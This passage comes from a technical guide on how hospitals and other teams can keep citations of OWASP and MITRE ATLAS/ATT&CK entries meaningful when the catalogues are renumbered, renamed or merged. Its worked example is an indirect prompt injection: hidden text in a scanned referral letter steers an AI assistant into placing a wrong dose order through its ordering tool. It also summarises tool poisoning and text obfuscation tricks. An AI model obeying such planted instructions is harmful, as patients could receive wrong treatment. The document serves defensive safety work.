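"Plugin compromise" in the old title sounds like tampering with the plugin itself, whereas "tool invocation" in the new one means that an attacker gets the agent to use a tool that may be working normally. The new title fits H-07 better, because the team was concerned about an attacker using the assistant's legitimate access to place an order. Another team may have read the old title literally and cited AML.T0053 for a plugin that an attacker had altered. Since March 2026 that attack has had its own technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), so the second team's citation would now lead to a description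 of a different attack.

Many other titles have changed only in wording. Older ATLAS data used "ML" where the current file uses "AI". For example, an update to the copy of ATLAS in MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, still shows "Train Proxy via Gathered ML Artifacts", which is now "Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts". MITRE missed at least one case, as its description of the Persistence tactic still mentions "modified ML artifacts". The title of AML.T0001 changed more. It is "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis" in a copy of the data from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and is now "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" in MITRE's.

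MITRE was still renaming entries in mid-2026. AML.T0020 was called "Poison Training Data" in the May release and "Training Data Poisoning" in the July release. LLM03 in OWASP's 2023 list has the same title, so searching a hazard log for that phrase may now return citations of both catalogues.

The data file has no field for former titles. Someone who finds only "LLM Plugin Compromise" in an old document can't trace it to AML.T0053 using the current file, and needs an old copy or the release notes. The file also gives each entry a UUID, a long machine-generated identifier, but this may not help either, because the UUID for AML.T0001 in CIRCL's copy differs from the one in MITRE's July file. The short ATLAS number is the only identifier that matches in both.

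### Wider descriptions and new sub-techniques

MITRE can also change what an entry covers without changing its number or title, which is harder to notice than a new title. It seems to have done this to AML.T0053 on 31 July 2026, probably by adding the passage on deep links and similar ways for an agent to open applications outside its set of tools. Readers can't confirm the timing from the file, because MITRE keeps only the latest modification date and text.

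This passage matters more to the hospital than the new title because it casts doubt on the fixed tool list in H-07. The hospital's engineers would have to find out whether the assistant can open links and, if so, whether opening one would make any application on the same machine change an order. If the assistant runs on a server with no such applications, the wider description does not change the hazard.

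MITRE sometimes puts new material in a sub-technique instead. In 2024, AML.T0051 had two sub-techniques, Direct and Indirect. Version 5.0.0 added Triggered (AML.T0051.002), for a prompt injection that an attacker sets off through a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The description of AML.T0051 now mentions all three.

H-07 cites Indirect, which is still correct because the malicious text reaches the assistant through a letter and not through its user. But the attack also fits Triggered if the assistant starts work whenever a new letter arrives. A related entry, Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002), gives incoming emails and newly added documents as examples of events that can activate an agent. The distinction could affect the risk rating, because a clerk who has to open the letter first might notice something odd.

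The entry for AML.T0051.001 does not mention its new sibling, Triggered, so a maintainer who checks only the cited entries will miss it. MITRE announced Triggered with the September 2025 release, but the July 2026 file gives its creation date as 4 November 2025. A maintainer who looks for new entries by date could therefore wrongly conclude that MITRE added it after version 5.0.0.

A new top-level technique can also match an old record more closely than the entries that record cites. MITRE's file dates Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) to October 2025. It covers malicious prompts that an attacker plants in a system for an AI to read later, including instructions in images, screenshots and invoices that enter through optical character recognition. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), from March 2025, covers text that is very small or the same colour as its background.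 Together they describe the hidden text in the scanned referral letter more precisely than anything the hospital's team could have cited in 2024. The team made no mistake and its citation isn't broken, but a reader would learn more about how such a letter might work from the newer entries.

MITRE also uses revisions to distinguish between similar techniques. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), last modified on 31 July 2026, concerns false or malicious data in a source that an agent's tool reads. Its description now refers readers to AML.T0093 if the attacker used a public-facing application, to Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) if the agent fetched the content from the attacker's website, and to a sub-technique of AML.T0110 if the tool itself altered its results. These notes help a team choose a code and can show that an earlier choice no longer fits.

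### Three techniques that became one

In July 2026, MITRE added Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115) to ATLAS, with the sub-techniques Datasets, Models and AI Agent Tools. The ATLAS file that lists it doesn't include AML.T0019, AML.T0058 or AML.T0104. MITRE almost certainly merged those three into the new technique, although the file doesn't record a merger.

Two of the old titles are fairly easy to recover. AICSR's copy of the May release lists techniques in numerical order, with Publish Poisoned Datasets between Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) and Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), so AML.T0019 must have been Publish Poisoned Datasets. AI Era reports that the February 2026 release added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. That title fits AML.T0104, because the techniques numbered just before and after it date from 28 and 30 January. By elimination, AML.T0058 was probably the entry on poisoned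 models.

The May release of MITRE ATLAS had 101 techniques. Only 98 of the techniques in the July file date from 27 May or earlier, so three had disappeared since May. MITRE added AML.T0113 and AML.T0114 in June and AML.T0115 in July, which brought the total back to 101, so comparing the two totals alone would not reveal these changes.

The entry for AML.T0115 doesn't include the old numbers, and the data file has no deprecation marker for them. A release note may explain the merger, as one did for the renaming of AML.T0053, but a script that reads only the data file can't detect the merger. In ATT&CK, by contrast, MITRE marks entries withdrawn without a replacement as deprecated, so it can restore them later. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announced the return of a deprecated mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11, nine major versions earlier.

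Suppose the hospital had also fine-tuned a model from a public registry and had cited AML.T0058 for the risk that an attacker had poisoned it. The risk is unchanged, and the new AML.T0115.001 covers poisoned models on public registries, but a search for AML.T0058 in the July file finds nothing. This is better than what happens with the OWASP list, where an old number leads to a different risk and the reader may not notice. However, any script the team uses has to report a missing code as a problem. A script that goes through the entries in the new file and looks for records that cite each one would never check AML.T0058.

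Twelve other numbers between AML.T0000 and AML.T0115 have no entry either. Some may never have appeared in a release, and others may be the former numbers of techniques that MITRE moved. MITRE appears to have moved AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), which dates from May 2021. Its parent, External Harms, dates from October 2022, so the sub-technique can't have had its current number from the start. An ATLAS number therefore changes when MITRE moves the entry within the hierarchy, for example by turning a technique into a sub-technique.

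The merger also shows that MITRE can change an entry's text without changing its modification date. Three other entries, AML.T0008.002, AML.T0079 and AML.T0109, link to AML.T0115 or its sub-techniques, yet their modification date is 27 May 2026, two months before AML.T0115 existed. This probably happens because MITRE generates the file from templates, as the older guide describes, so a change to a link can reach many entries without anyone editing them. One entry, AML.T0016.002, still contains a template command where a link should be.

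These changes are harmless, but other links in the file are wrong. The entry on using a stolen web session cookie (AML.T0091.001) should link to the technique for stealing one (AML.T0113), but it links to Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103). A maintainer who copies codes from links inside descriptions, instead of from the entries themselves, could bring this error into a hazard log.

### Links to ATT&CK that go out of date

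Many ATLAS entries refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, including 14 of the 16 tactics. The July 2026 file links the ATLAS tactic Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) to TA0005, which was ATT&CK's number for its own Defense Evasion tactic. ATT&CK's Enterprise section, which covers ordinary office and cloud systems, no longer has a tactic of that name. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Whichever of the two now has the number TA0005 covers only part of what the ATLAS entry refers to.

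MITRE last modified AML.TA0007 in April 2025, a year before the split. The ATLAS entry was correct when MITRE wrote it and became outdated because of a revision to ATT&CK, so a comparison of two ATLAS releases would show no change. This happened even though MITRE publishes both catalogues. ATT&CK's main releases come out each April and October, and MITRE could have updated the link in at least two ATLAS releases after the April ATT&CK release. MITRE may have corrected it since July, so anyone who relies on the link should check the newest file.

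The reference consists of a number and a web address, with no ATT&CK version, just as "LLM07" appears in the hospital's log without a version. If MITRE had written "TA0005 in version 18.1", the reference would still have an exact meaning, because MITRE keeps old versions of the ATT&CK website. Without the version, a reader has to notice that the names don't match, then compare the dates of the two catalogues to work out which version MITRE meant.

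This stale link doesn't affect H-07, which cites no tactics. But a team that used ATLAS's references to import all the detection methods or controls under TA0005 from ATT&CK could miss the material that MITRE had moved to the other tactic, and its log wouldn't show the gap.

Links can also be missing because ATT&CK has added techniques since the ATLAS file was published. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. In the July ATLAS file, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has no ATT&CK reference, since ATT&CK had no such technique at the time. The hospital's team could now also cite an ATT&CK entry for the cause in H-07, but the links in the July file wouldn't lead to it.

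## How to write a citation that survives a revision

OWASP's citation rules for two of its other documents both deal with renumbering. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a list of security requirements for web applications. Its identifiers may change between versions, so OWASP asks writers to include the version, as in "v5.0.0-1.2.5". For its guide to testing websites, OWASP recommends the form "WSTG-v42-INFO-02", where "v42" means version 4.2. Under both rules, an identifier without a version refers to the latest text.

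If an assessor read the hospital's log that way, the "LLM07" in record H-07 would now mean Misinformation. Under a date-based rule like the Ministry of Defence's, it would still mean Insecure Plugin Design. Either convention is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from a bare identifier which one the writer followed.

A version pin is a citation that gives both the identifier and the release, such as "LLM07:2025". A durable citation needs more fields, because the reader also has to find the text, confirm that it is the text the team used, and understand why the team cited it.

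### The fields of a citation

| Field | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | Confusion with another list that has similar codes |
| Release | A lookup in an edition with different numbers or wording |
| Identifier | Failed searches, and mix-ups between entries with the same title |
| Title as published | A misprinted code or a wrong release that nobody notices |
| Date read | Uncertainty about the text if the release is missing or the publisher edited it quietly |
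| Link to a permanent copy | Dead links, and pages that the publisher has overwritten |
| Hash of the stored text | A stored copy that someone has altered or replaced |
| Job of the citation | The wrong kind of review when the entry changes |
| Why the entry applies here | A general description that nobody can connect to the system |

Including the title alongside the identifier can help readers trace a citation when the identifier is wrong or the release is missing. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of threats to cloud services. Its *Insecure Plugin* maps one of these threats to "LLLM07" in the OWASP list, with an extra L, and to AML.T0053 in ATLAS, without giving a release for either. It also gives their titles, "Insecure Plugin Design" and "LLM Plugin Compromise". The first appears in OWASP's 2023 edition but not in later ones, and MITRE dropped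 the second in ATLAS 5.0.0, so a reader can work out roughly which releases FINOS used.

FINOS's own codes change too. FINOS's *CCC.GenAI.TH07*, an older copy of the same record, lists the related capability as F25, while the newer copy lists it as CP25. Both copies contain the extra L.

The release number can be hard to find in a data file. dogesec, a threat intelligence project, shows ATLAS 4.7.0 in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat data. The collection's version field contains "0.1", and the release number appears only at the end of the description. An entry's creation date cannot replace the release number. The 4.7.0 collection has a modification date of October 2024 and already includes Erode Dataset Integrity, but MITRE's July 2026 file lists that entry's creation date as 12 March 2025.

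The date someone read an entry helps confirm which release they used. An engineer who read the OWASP list on 5 November 2024 can't have used the final 2025 edition, which came out later that month. The date is less reliable near a release, when even the publisher's own dates may differ. OWASP (2024) dates the download page for the 2025 edition to 17 November, two days before the announcement.

If the team writes down the job of the citation (origin, cause or coverage), a maintainer won't have to guess it two years later.

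A sentence explaining why the entry applies can reveal that the entry was a poor choice. OWASP's *LLM07*, the web version of the 2023 entry Insecure Plugin Design, covers only the creation of plugins and refers readers who use third-party plugins to the supply chain entry, which was then numbered LLM05. Insecure Plugin Design therefore fits H-07 well if the hospital's developers built the link to the ordering system. If the hospital bought the link, the supply chain entry would have been closer. The code alone doesn't show whether anyone at the hospital considered this.

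### Record H-07 before and after

The citations field of H-07 contains "LLM07; AML.T0051.001; AML.T0053". Suppose the log's edit history shows that these codes were added on 5 November 2024, and suppose the hospital built the ordering link itself. The team probably used ATLAS 4.7.0, since MITRE's list of updates includes none between October 2024 and March 2025. Dogesec's listing of that version includes the titles of both ATLAS entries.

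| Field | First citation | Second citation | Third citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | MITRE ATLAS | MITRE ATLAS |
| Release | 2023 edition, v1.1 | 4.7.0 (inferred from date) | 4.7.0 (inferred from date) |
| Identifier | LLM07 | AML.T0051.001 | AML.T0053 |
| Title as published | Insecure Plugin Design | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | LLM Plugin Compromise |
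| Date read | 5 November 2024 | 5 November 2024 | 5 November 2024 |
| Permanent copy | PDF in the hospital's archive, saved December 2026 | Data file in the archive, saved December 2026 | Same data file |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the PDF | SHA-256 of the data file | Same hash |
| Job | Origin, cause and coverage | Cause | Cause |
| Why it applies | The ordering tool treats whatever the assistant sends as a clinician's request | The assistant reads scanned letters whose text the sender controls | An instruction in a letter could make the assistant place an order through the tool |

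This restores the citations to what the team meant in 2024. Moving them to a newer release is a separate step that requires someone to judge the content.

The words "inferred from date" should stay in the record. If the edit history were missing, "release unknown" would be better than a plausible guess, because a later reader would mistake the guess for a fact. The hashes can show that the stored files haven't changed since December 2026, but not that an engineer read those files in 2024.

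Four of the nine fields (catalogue, release, copy and hash) are the same for every citation from one release, so a team needn't retype them for each of several hundred citations. It can keep them in a small table of sources and give each source a short name. Each record then needs only the source name, identifier, title, date, job and reason.

### How to keep a copy

The team needs a copy of each release it cites. Of the three catalogues, ATT&CK has the best public archive. MITRE keeps old versions of the ATT&CK website at permanent links from version 3.0 onwards, but has no website for versions 1.0 and 2.0.

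The archive keeps one site per major version, with the text of the last minor release. For example, MITRE's version list dates version 18.1 from 28 October 2025, but its *Changelog* shows that version 18.0 came out that day and 18.1 followed on 13 November. Anyone who follows a citation of version 18.0 will therefore find the text of 18.1, which may contain small corrections. Since September 2025, MITRE has archived only the pages for ATT&CK's objects, such as techniques, and links to old resource pages now lead to the latest version. MITRE warns in its *Archived Changelog* that links may break over time because nobody actively maintains the page.

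MITRE publishes dated ATLAS data files in a public repository that uses Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Ecosyste.ms' index entry *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* listed 29 tags there in spring 2026. A tag is a label for one state of the repository, usually a release. MITRE's instructions let users copy the whole repository or link directly to a file, but a direct link to the main branch always opens the newest file. A citation should link to a tag or, better, a commit, which is a single recorded state of the repository. MITRE could move a tag to different content, but it can't do that with a commit because the commit's identifier depends on its content.

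OWASP issues each edition of the LLM list as a separate document. It has separate pages for the 2025 and 2026 editions, and still hosts the 2023 PDF and web pages for that edition's entries. For its testing guide, OWASP advises linking to a numbered version, never to an address containing "stable" or "latest", and that advice also applies here.

The hospital should keep its own copy even if there is a good public archive, because a publisher can reorganise its website at any time. The maintainer downloads the complete document or data file, computes its hash, and stores both with the safety case evidence, where ordinary users can't overwrite them. A hash is a short string computed from a file. With a function such as SHA-256, changing one character in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who opens the copy later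 can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one to check that the file hasn't changed.

Hashing a single entry's text is useful too, because the wording can differ under the same code and title. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has its own copy of AML.T0053, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The copy has the same code and title as the entry in the July 2026 ATLAS file but lacks the paragraph on deep links, which supports the view that MITRE added that paragraph later. Two engineers could therefore both cite "AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation" after reading different descriptions.

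ATLAS descriptions run over several lines in the data file, so a new line break would change the entry hash even if the wording stayed the same. A script should extract the description, replace every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, and hash the result. The team has to record this procedure so that others can reproduce the hash.

A hash can't be turned back into text, so it is useless without the copy. If the team has no copy, someone else's may help. For example, dogesec's listing of ATLAS 4.7.0 has "Publish Poisoned Models" between LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) and Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), so that was almost certainly the title of the missing AML.T0058. But such copies aren't always complete. A web crawler saved Glexia's *MITRE ATT&CK® v19.1*, a page on a security company's website, as an empty frame before its data had loaded.

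### Licences for stored copies

OWASP publishes the LLM list under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence. Anyone may copy and share the text if they credit OWASP, and anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. The hospital can store the PDF. If it includes reworded OWASP text in its hazard log and sends the log to a supplier, it should ask whether the share-alike condition applies to those passages.

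On its ATLAS updates page, MITRE reserves all rights but also describes the material as approved for public release with unlimited distribution. That approval concerns disclosure and may not replace a copyright licence. Ecosyste.ms lists the ATLAS repository's licence only as "other", so the maintainer has to read the licence file.

ATT&CK's software and content have different terms. MITRE's *Notice* (2025) puts a Python library for ATT&CK under the Apache 2.0 licence but refers separately to ATT&CK's Terms of Use. Glexia's page carries MITRE's copyright notice and states that Glexia reproduces the work with permission. A hospital that stores ATT&CK pages should check the current terms and keep any notice they require with the copy.

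### Three policies for pins

Standards bodies have long had to decide what happens to a reference when the cited document changes. oneM2M's *Informative references*, part of a standard for machine-to-machine communication, distinguishes specific references, where only the cited version applies, from non-specific ones, where the latest version applies. A hazard log can use either kind, or it can cite a specific version and switch to a newer one only after a review.

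A team that pins a citation to one version and leaves it there is following the ISO/IEC rule for dated references, under which only the cited edition applies. This takes almost no effort, and an assessor in 2030 can open the text the team used and judge the team's reasoning on the information it had. But the team may never hear about new attacks. With AML.T0053 pinned to version 4.7.0, H-07 would be traceable, but nobody would have a reason to ask whether the assistant can open deep links.

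Always following the latest release solves that problem in principle, since anyone who looks up the code gets MITRE's newest description. This suits a security dashboard, where people want current threats and nobody has signed off the old wording. In a hazard log, it lets a publisher change the meaning of an approved record. The clinical safety officer signed H-07 in 2024, and under this policy the OWASP code in that record would since have referred to two other entries. ATLAS codes are more stable, so the policy does less damage there, but any damage is harder to notice.

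The third policy keeps the pin until someone has read the new text and decided what it means for the system. DICOM, the medical imaging standard, takes a similar approach in its *Normative References*, which cite particular editions but encourage parties to agreements based on the standard to investigate whether they can apply the most recent ones. The third policy is the best one for a citation that names a cause, because it preserves the approved meaning and still gives the team a chance to learn from the new text.

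Pinning a version and reviewing each new release fails if the team can't keep up. ATLAS now comes out monthly, and a team that postpones every review is in practice leaving its pins at the old version. A team under pressure may also update the pins without reading the changes, which amounts to following the latest release but takes more work. Software can enforce the pin, but it can't ensure that anyone reads the changes. For instance, MITRE's ATLAS website includes the data repository as a Git submodule. The submodule stays at one commit until someone runs an update command and commits the result, which they can do without opening the file.

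The team can use different policies for different citations. If a code records only where an idea came from, it should keep its pin forever, because the history won't change. A claim that the team considered a whole catalogue should name the release it covers, and the team has to check the claim against each new release it wants to include.

### An unchanged pin

Suppose an assessor opens H-07 in December 2026 and finds AML.T0053 still pinned to version 4.7.0. The team may have read the July 2026 text, established that the assistant can't open links, and decided to keep the pin, or nobody may have looked at the entry since 2024. The citation would be the same either way, so it isn't evidence that the analysis is current.

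The team can fix this by recording each comparison separately from the pin. A useful note would be "Compared with ATLAS 2026.07 on 4 December 2026; the assistant cannot open links; no change to causes or rating", followed by the reviewer's name. The assessor can then check, for example, whether the assistant can open links.

A recent comparison doesn't account for changes to the hospital's own system. If the hospital gives the assistant a web browser in January, the note will be wrong even though MITRE has changed nothing. Pinning the note to the newest release doesn't prove much by itself either, because someone can update the release number without rechecking the note.

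### A baseline for the whole log

A baseline is the release of each catalogue that the team has chosen for the whole log. It might appear on the front page as "OWASP LLM list: 2026 edition; ATLAS: 2026.07". New records cite the baseline release, and any claim of coverage refers to it.

The pin in H-07 identifies the text behind one citation, while the baseline is the release the team intends to compare every record with. H-07 can therefore cite the 2023 edition in a log with a 2026 baseline. If it does but has no note of a comparison with the 2026 edition, it belongs on the maintainer's list of unfinished work.

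Replacing pins with the baseline is dangerous. A team might save space by writing bare codes in the records and naming the edition once on the front page. If somebody later changes "2023" to "2026" on that page, every OWASP code in the log except LLM01 changes meaning, and no record shows an edit.

Commercial products often skip catalogue versions when they update. According to ThreatConnect's *CAL Release Notes*, the company's threat intelligence service moved directly from ATLAS 4.9.1 to 5.5.0, "incorporating 12 new techniques" for a total of 97. But more than 20 must have been new, because MITRE counted only 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, which came after 4.9.1. This is true even if MITRE's count was about ten too low. A hospital that relied on the vendor's summary to plan its reviews would have underestimated the work.

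### How far a record should depend on a catalogue

Some of these difficulties arise because a record relies on a catalogue's text instead of its own. A team can test for this by deleting the citations and reading what is left. If the record fully describes the hazard, its causes and its controls in the system's own terms, it will keep its meaning, though it will no longer show where the idea came from or which published text supports it.

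H-07 nearly passes. Without its codes, a reader still learns that hidden text in a letter could lead the assistant to write a wrong dose into the ordering system. But the record does not describe the weakness in the ordering link that made the team cite LLM07. One of OWASP's examples in the 2023 entry is a plugin that treats everything from the model as the user's own input and acts on it without further authorisation. The hospital should add its own version to the cause field, such as "The ordering tool accepts any dose the assistant sends and does not check who requested it". Its engineers would then still know what to fix if OWASP withdrew the entry.

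People who want catalogue numbers in the record also have good reason, because software can check a code much more easily than a sentence. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes a schema from the company's sample code in which every risk related to LLM application security should have exactly one code from LLM01 to LLM10. In strict mode, the tool blocks a commit if the code is missing. Checking against the permitted codes would also have rejected FINOS's "LLLM07".

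But AWS's check tests only the form of the code. The schema is based on the 2025 edition, and all ten codes are also valid in the 2023 and 2026 editions. A risk about insecure plugins with the old code LLM07 would pass, as would every existing record if AWS adopted the 2026 list without changing the codes. AWS could avoid this by including the year in the permitted values. The web scanner ZAP does something similar with version numbers for OWASP's testing guide. Its *Alert Tag* shows "WSTG-v42-SESS-04" with a link to the page for version 4.2, so a program can sort the alerts and a person can find the right text.

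A shared vocabulary also makes records easier to find. dogesec says its analysts increasingly use ATLAS to classify their research in a standard way. In a hospital's log, one engineer may write "poisoned letter" and another "malicious referral", and a search for either phrase will miss the other record. If both records cite AML.T0051.001, a search for that ID will find them.

The best argument for relying on the catalogue's text is that a team's own description may be too narrow. Engineers tend to write down the version of an attack they thought of, and the hospital's team thought of an assistant that misuses a tool on its list. MITRE's description now also covers ways around such a list. If the team had written only its own sentence and no code, a search for records affected by MITRE's change would have missed H-07.

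The record should describe the cause in full and cite the catalogue code in a separate, searchable field. The code should not replace the description, because MITRE can add a new route to an attack, but only the hospital can establish whether that route exists in its system and how it might harm a patient. The team will have to write some things twice, and the description and the cited entry will sometimes come to differ, but anyone who reads both can see the difference.

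## How to compare two releases and classify the changes

A maintainer with a stored copy of the pinned release can compare it with the newest one, entry by entry. If the catalogue has a data file, as ATLAS does, a script can find nearly all the differences. A person still has to decide what each difference means, and these decisions are easier to check later if everyone on the team uses the same labels for them.

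### Ten kinds of change

| Change | What the publisher did | Effect on a record that cites the entry | Closest ATT&CK category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Published an entry on a new subject | No citation breaks, but the new entry may fit an old record better, and a claim of full coverage may no longer hold | New object |
| Wording corrected | Fixed a typo, link or metadata | None, though a hash of the old text won't match the new text | Patch |
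| Renamed | Changed the title but not the subject | The code still works; searches for the old title fail | Version change |
| Scope widened | Extended the entry to more attacks or systems | The citation is still right, but the record may lack a cause that the entry now covers | Version change |
| Scope narrowed | Excluded something the entry used to cover | The record's cause may now fall outside the entry | Version change |
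| Split | Divided one subject among several entries | The old code covers part of the subject or nothing, and someone has to choose a successor | Revocation or version change, plus new objects |
| Merged | Combined several entries into one | Old codes may fail, and the successor is broader than the entry the team chose | Revocation |
| Renumbered | Gave the same subject a new code | The old code leads nowhere, or to a different subject | Revocation plus new object |
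| Withdrawn | Removed the entry without a replacement | The newest release no longer supports the citation, but the hazard remains | Deprecation or deletion |
| Restored | Brought back a withdrawn entry | The citation works again, and any note that the entry is gone is out of date | None |

One entry can undergo several of these changes at once. Between 2025 and 2026, OWASP renamed, renumbered and widened its entry on system prompts. The maintainer should record all three changes, because correcting the title and code in a hazard record doesn't account for the wider scope.

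The hardest distinction is between corrected wording and a wider scope. A useful test is whether the new text covers any attack, system or condition that the old text left out. If this is unclear, "scope widened" is the safer label because it prompts someone to check the record.

Longer text doesn't always mean a wider scope, because some sentences narrow what an entry covers. For example, MITRE ends its ATLAS entry on AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) by suggesting that ordinary malware that merely arrives in a tool package may belong under other entries.

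A change in metadata can also affect scope. ATLAS now lists "platforms" for each technique. The hospital's record H-07 cites AML.T0053, whose only platform is "Agentic AI". If MITRE added "Generative AI", the entry would apply to more systems even if its description stayed the same. A change in the maturity field, say from "Demonstrated" to "Realized", doesn't change what the entry describes but may affect the likelihood rating, so the maintainer should note it separately.

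When a publisher splits an entry, one of the parts may keep the old code. ATT&CK version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth kept the code TA0005 and Defense Impairment got the new code TA0112, according to *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, a news item from the security company Positive Technologies. The old reference to TA0005 in ATLAS therefore leads only to Stealth.

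### ATT&CK's change categories

MITRE gives every ATT&CK entry its own version number, separate from the release number. This helps with citations, because an unchanged entry keeps its version number in a new release. ATLAS entries have dates but no version numbers.

In its notes for version 20, MITRE classifies a version change such as 1.0 to 2.0 as major, one such as 1.0 to 1.1 as minor, and an irregular one such as 1.0 to 1.2 as "other". A patch corrects something like a typo, a web address or metadata and leaves the version number unchanged. These definitions don't cover scope, so a maintainer can't assume that every major change widens an entry or that every minor one is harmless.

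Patches, which leave the version number unchanged, are common. MITRE lists 33 data components (kinds of log data that help detect attacks) as changed in the Enterprise section of version 20.0, and 20 of them kept their version number. A script that compared only version numbers would skip those 20. Skipping them is acceptable if MITRE used the patch category strictly, but a script that also compares the text does not depend on that.

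The script also has to read the right version field. MITRE describes three in the ATT&CK data, and only x_mitre_version changes with the content of the entry. The other two give the version of STIX, the data format, and the version of ATT&CK's own specification. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE centre that works with industry, shows x_mitre_version going from 2.0 to 3.0 in an entry on scheduled jobs, alongside changes to the entry's log sources.

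#### Revoked, deprecated and deleted entries

When MITRE replaces one ATT&CK entry with another, it revokes the old entry and adds a "revoked-by" relationship to the data, with the old entry as its source and the replacement as its target. A script can follow this relationship from the old code to the new one, but it can't do this for the three techniques that disappeared from ATLAS in July 2026.

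A deprecated entry has no replacement and stays in the data with a marker. Under MITRE's format rules since 2020, the first paragraph of the entry's description should usually give the reason for deprecation. A deleted entry is missing from the data. MITRE keeps revoked and deprecated entries so that workflows that depend on them don't break, according to its usage guide.

The same guide includes code for filtering out these entries, which is sensible for someone who wants only current techniques. But a maintainer who runs it before comparing two releases loses the information about what happened to the old codes, so every revoked entry looks like a deletion.

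A deprecated entry sometimes has a successor. In October 2020 MITRE deprecated the whole of PRE-ATT&CK, its separate catalogue of an attacker's preparations, and moved the content to two new tactics in the Enterprise section. It added pointers to the new location in the descriptions of the old entries. A script that follows only revoked-by relationships would class all the old entries as withdrawn, so a person should read the description of any deprecated entry that the log cites.

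A revoked-by relationship may not point to the new entry that best suits a record. Positive Technologies reports that in version 19 MITRE revoked Impair Defenses (T1562), merged it and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. If a record cites T1562 because an attacker might switch off cloud logging, version 19's separate entry on cloud logging fits it better than T1685. MITRE published a table of old and new codes for this change in JSON and CSV.

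Renumbered sub-techniques can look like new subjects. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques*, which compares ATT&CK versions 18.0 and 19.0, lists an entry on impersonating a trusted person or organisation under "Added Techniques". ATT&CK already had a technique called Impersonation (T1656) in version 16. A maintainer should therefore compare the added entries with the missing or revoked ones before labelling anything "added".

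#### A technique that came back

In October 2026, MITRE restored the mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had been out of use since version 12 came out in October 2022. A team that deleted its citations in 2022 would now have no code to search for and no easy way to tell which records the restoration affects. Marking the citations "withdrawn as of version 12" instead would have let the team find those records.

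MITRE's key to the changes has no category for restored entries. The list of changed mobile techniques in version 20 has headings for major version changes and patches, but not for new techniques. A script could find the restored technique by comparing the deprecation markers in the two releases, but would miss it if it looked only for new techniques.

#### Machine-readable changelogs

MITRE publishes a detailed changelog for each ATT&CK release as a web page and a machine-readable JSON file. *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* uses colours to mark the added, changed and deleted parts of a description. Another changelog shows old and new field values side by side, even for fields such as the modification time and the list of contributors.

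Each changelog covers the changes from one release to the next. A team with a stored copy of version 18.1 would need five changelogs to reach version 20.1, because MITRE released 19.0, 19.1, 19.2 and 20.0 in between. Comparing 18.1 with 20.1 directly is less work and leaves out changes that MITRE later reversed. The changelogs still show when a change happened and whether MITRE meant it as a patch.

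### Comparing two ATLAS files

For a structured file, the comparison takes only a few steps:

```
old = entries in the pinned release
new = entries in the newest release
cited = identifiers in the hazard log

for each id in cited but not in old:
    report "wrong release or misprint"

for each id in old but not in new:
    report "missing", with the old title and text

for each id in new but not in old:
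    report "new", with the title and text

for each id in both:
    compare title, description, parent, tactics,
            platforms and maturity
    if anything differs:
        report the old and new values

match missing entries with possible successors
send everything to a reader, cited entries first
the reader assigns one or more of the ten classes
```

The first check catches errors in the log itself. For example, if a record cites AML.T0110 but lists its catalogue version as 4.7.0, from 2024, the script reports an error because MITRE didn't create that technique until 2026.

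In the July 2026 file, MITRE keeps a technique's parent and tactics in a separate block at the end, not in the technique's entry. In that block, "specializes" links a sub-technique to its parent and "achieves" links a technique to a tactic. A script that reads only the techniques section would miss any change in these links. When the two releases use different file formats, the script has to convert both to the same simple structure before comparing them.

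AML.T0053 has changed in this way. The July file links it to Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, but the Lateral Movement tactic dates from October 2025, so MITRE must have added that link after the hospital's team cited the technique in 2024. In H-07 the attacker already moves from the assistant to the ordering system, so the new link adds little to that record. For a record about an assistant that only summarises letters, the link might prompt the team to ask which other systems the assistant can reach.

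The script should ignore line breaks and repeated spaces, but it should compare the targets of links inside descriptions, because these can show where a missing entry went. The July entry on buying expired web domains (AML.T0008.002) links to Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000). In the May file, that link presumably pointed to AML.T0019, the old entry on poisoned datasets. If so, the changed link identifies AML.T0115.000 as the successor to the missing AML.T0019.

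Old titles sometimes remain in link text as well. AML.T0020 is now called Training Data Poisoning, but the entry on compromised data in the supply chain (AML.T0010.002) still links to it as "Poison Training Data". Searching the whole file for a former title can therefore find the right code even after the title field has changed.

In older ATT&CK releases, a mitigation could have the same identifier as the technique it addressed, so MITRE advises filtering by object type when searching for a technique. Without that filter, a script comparing two releases might match a technique with a mitigation and report that MITRE had rewritten the entry.

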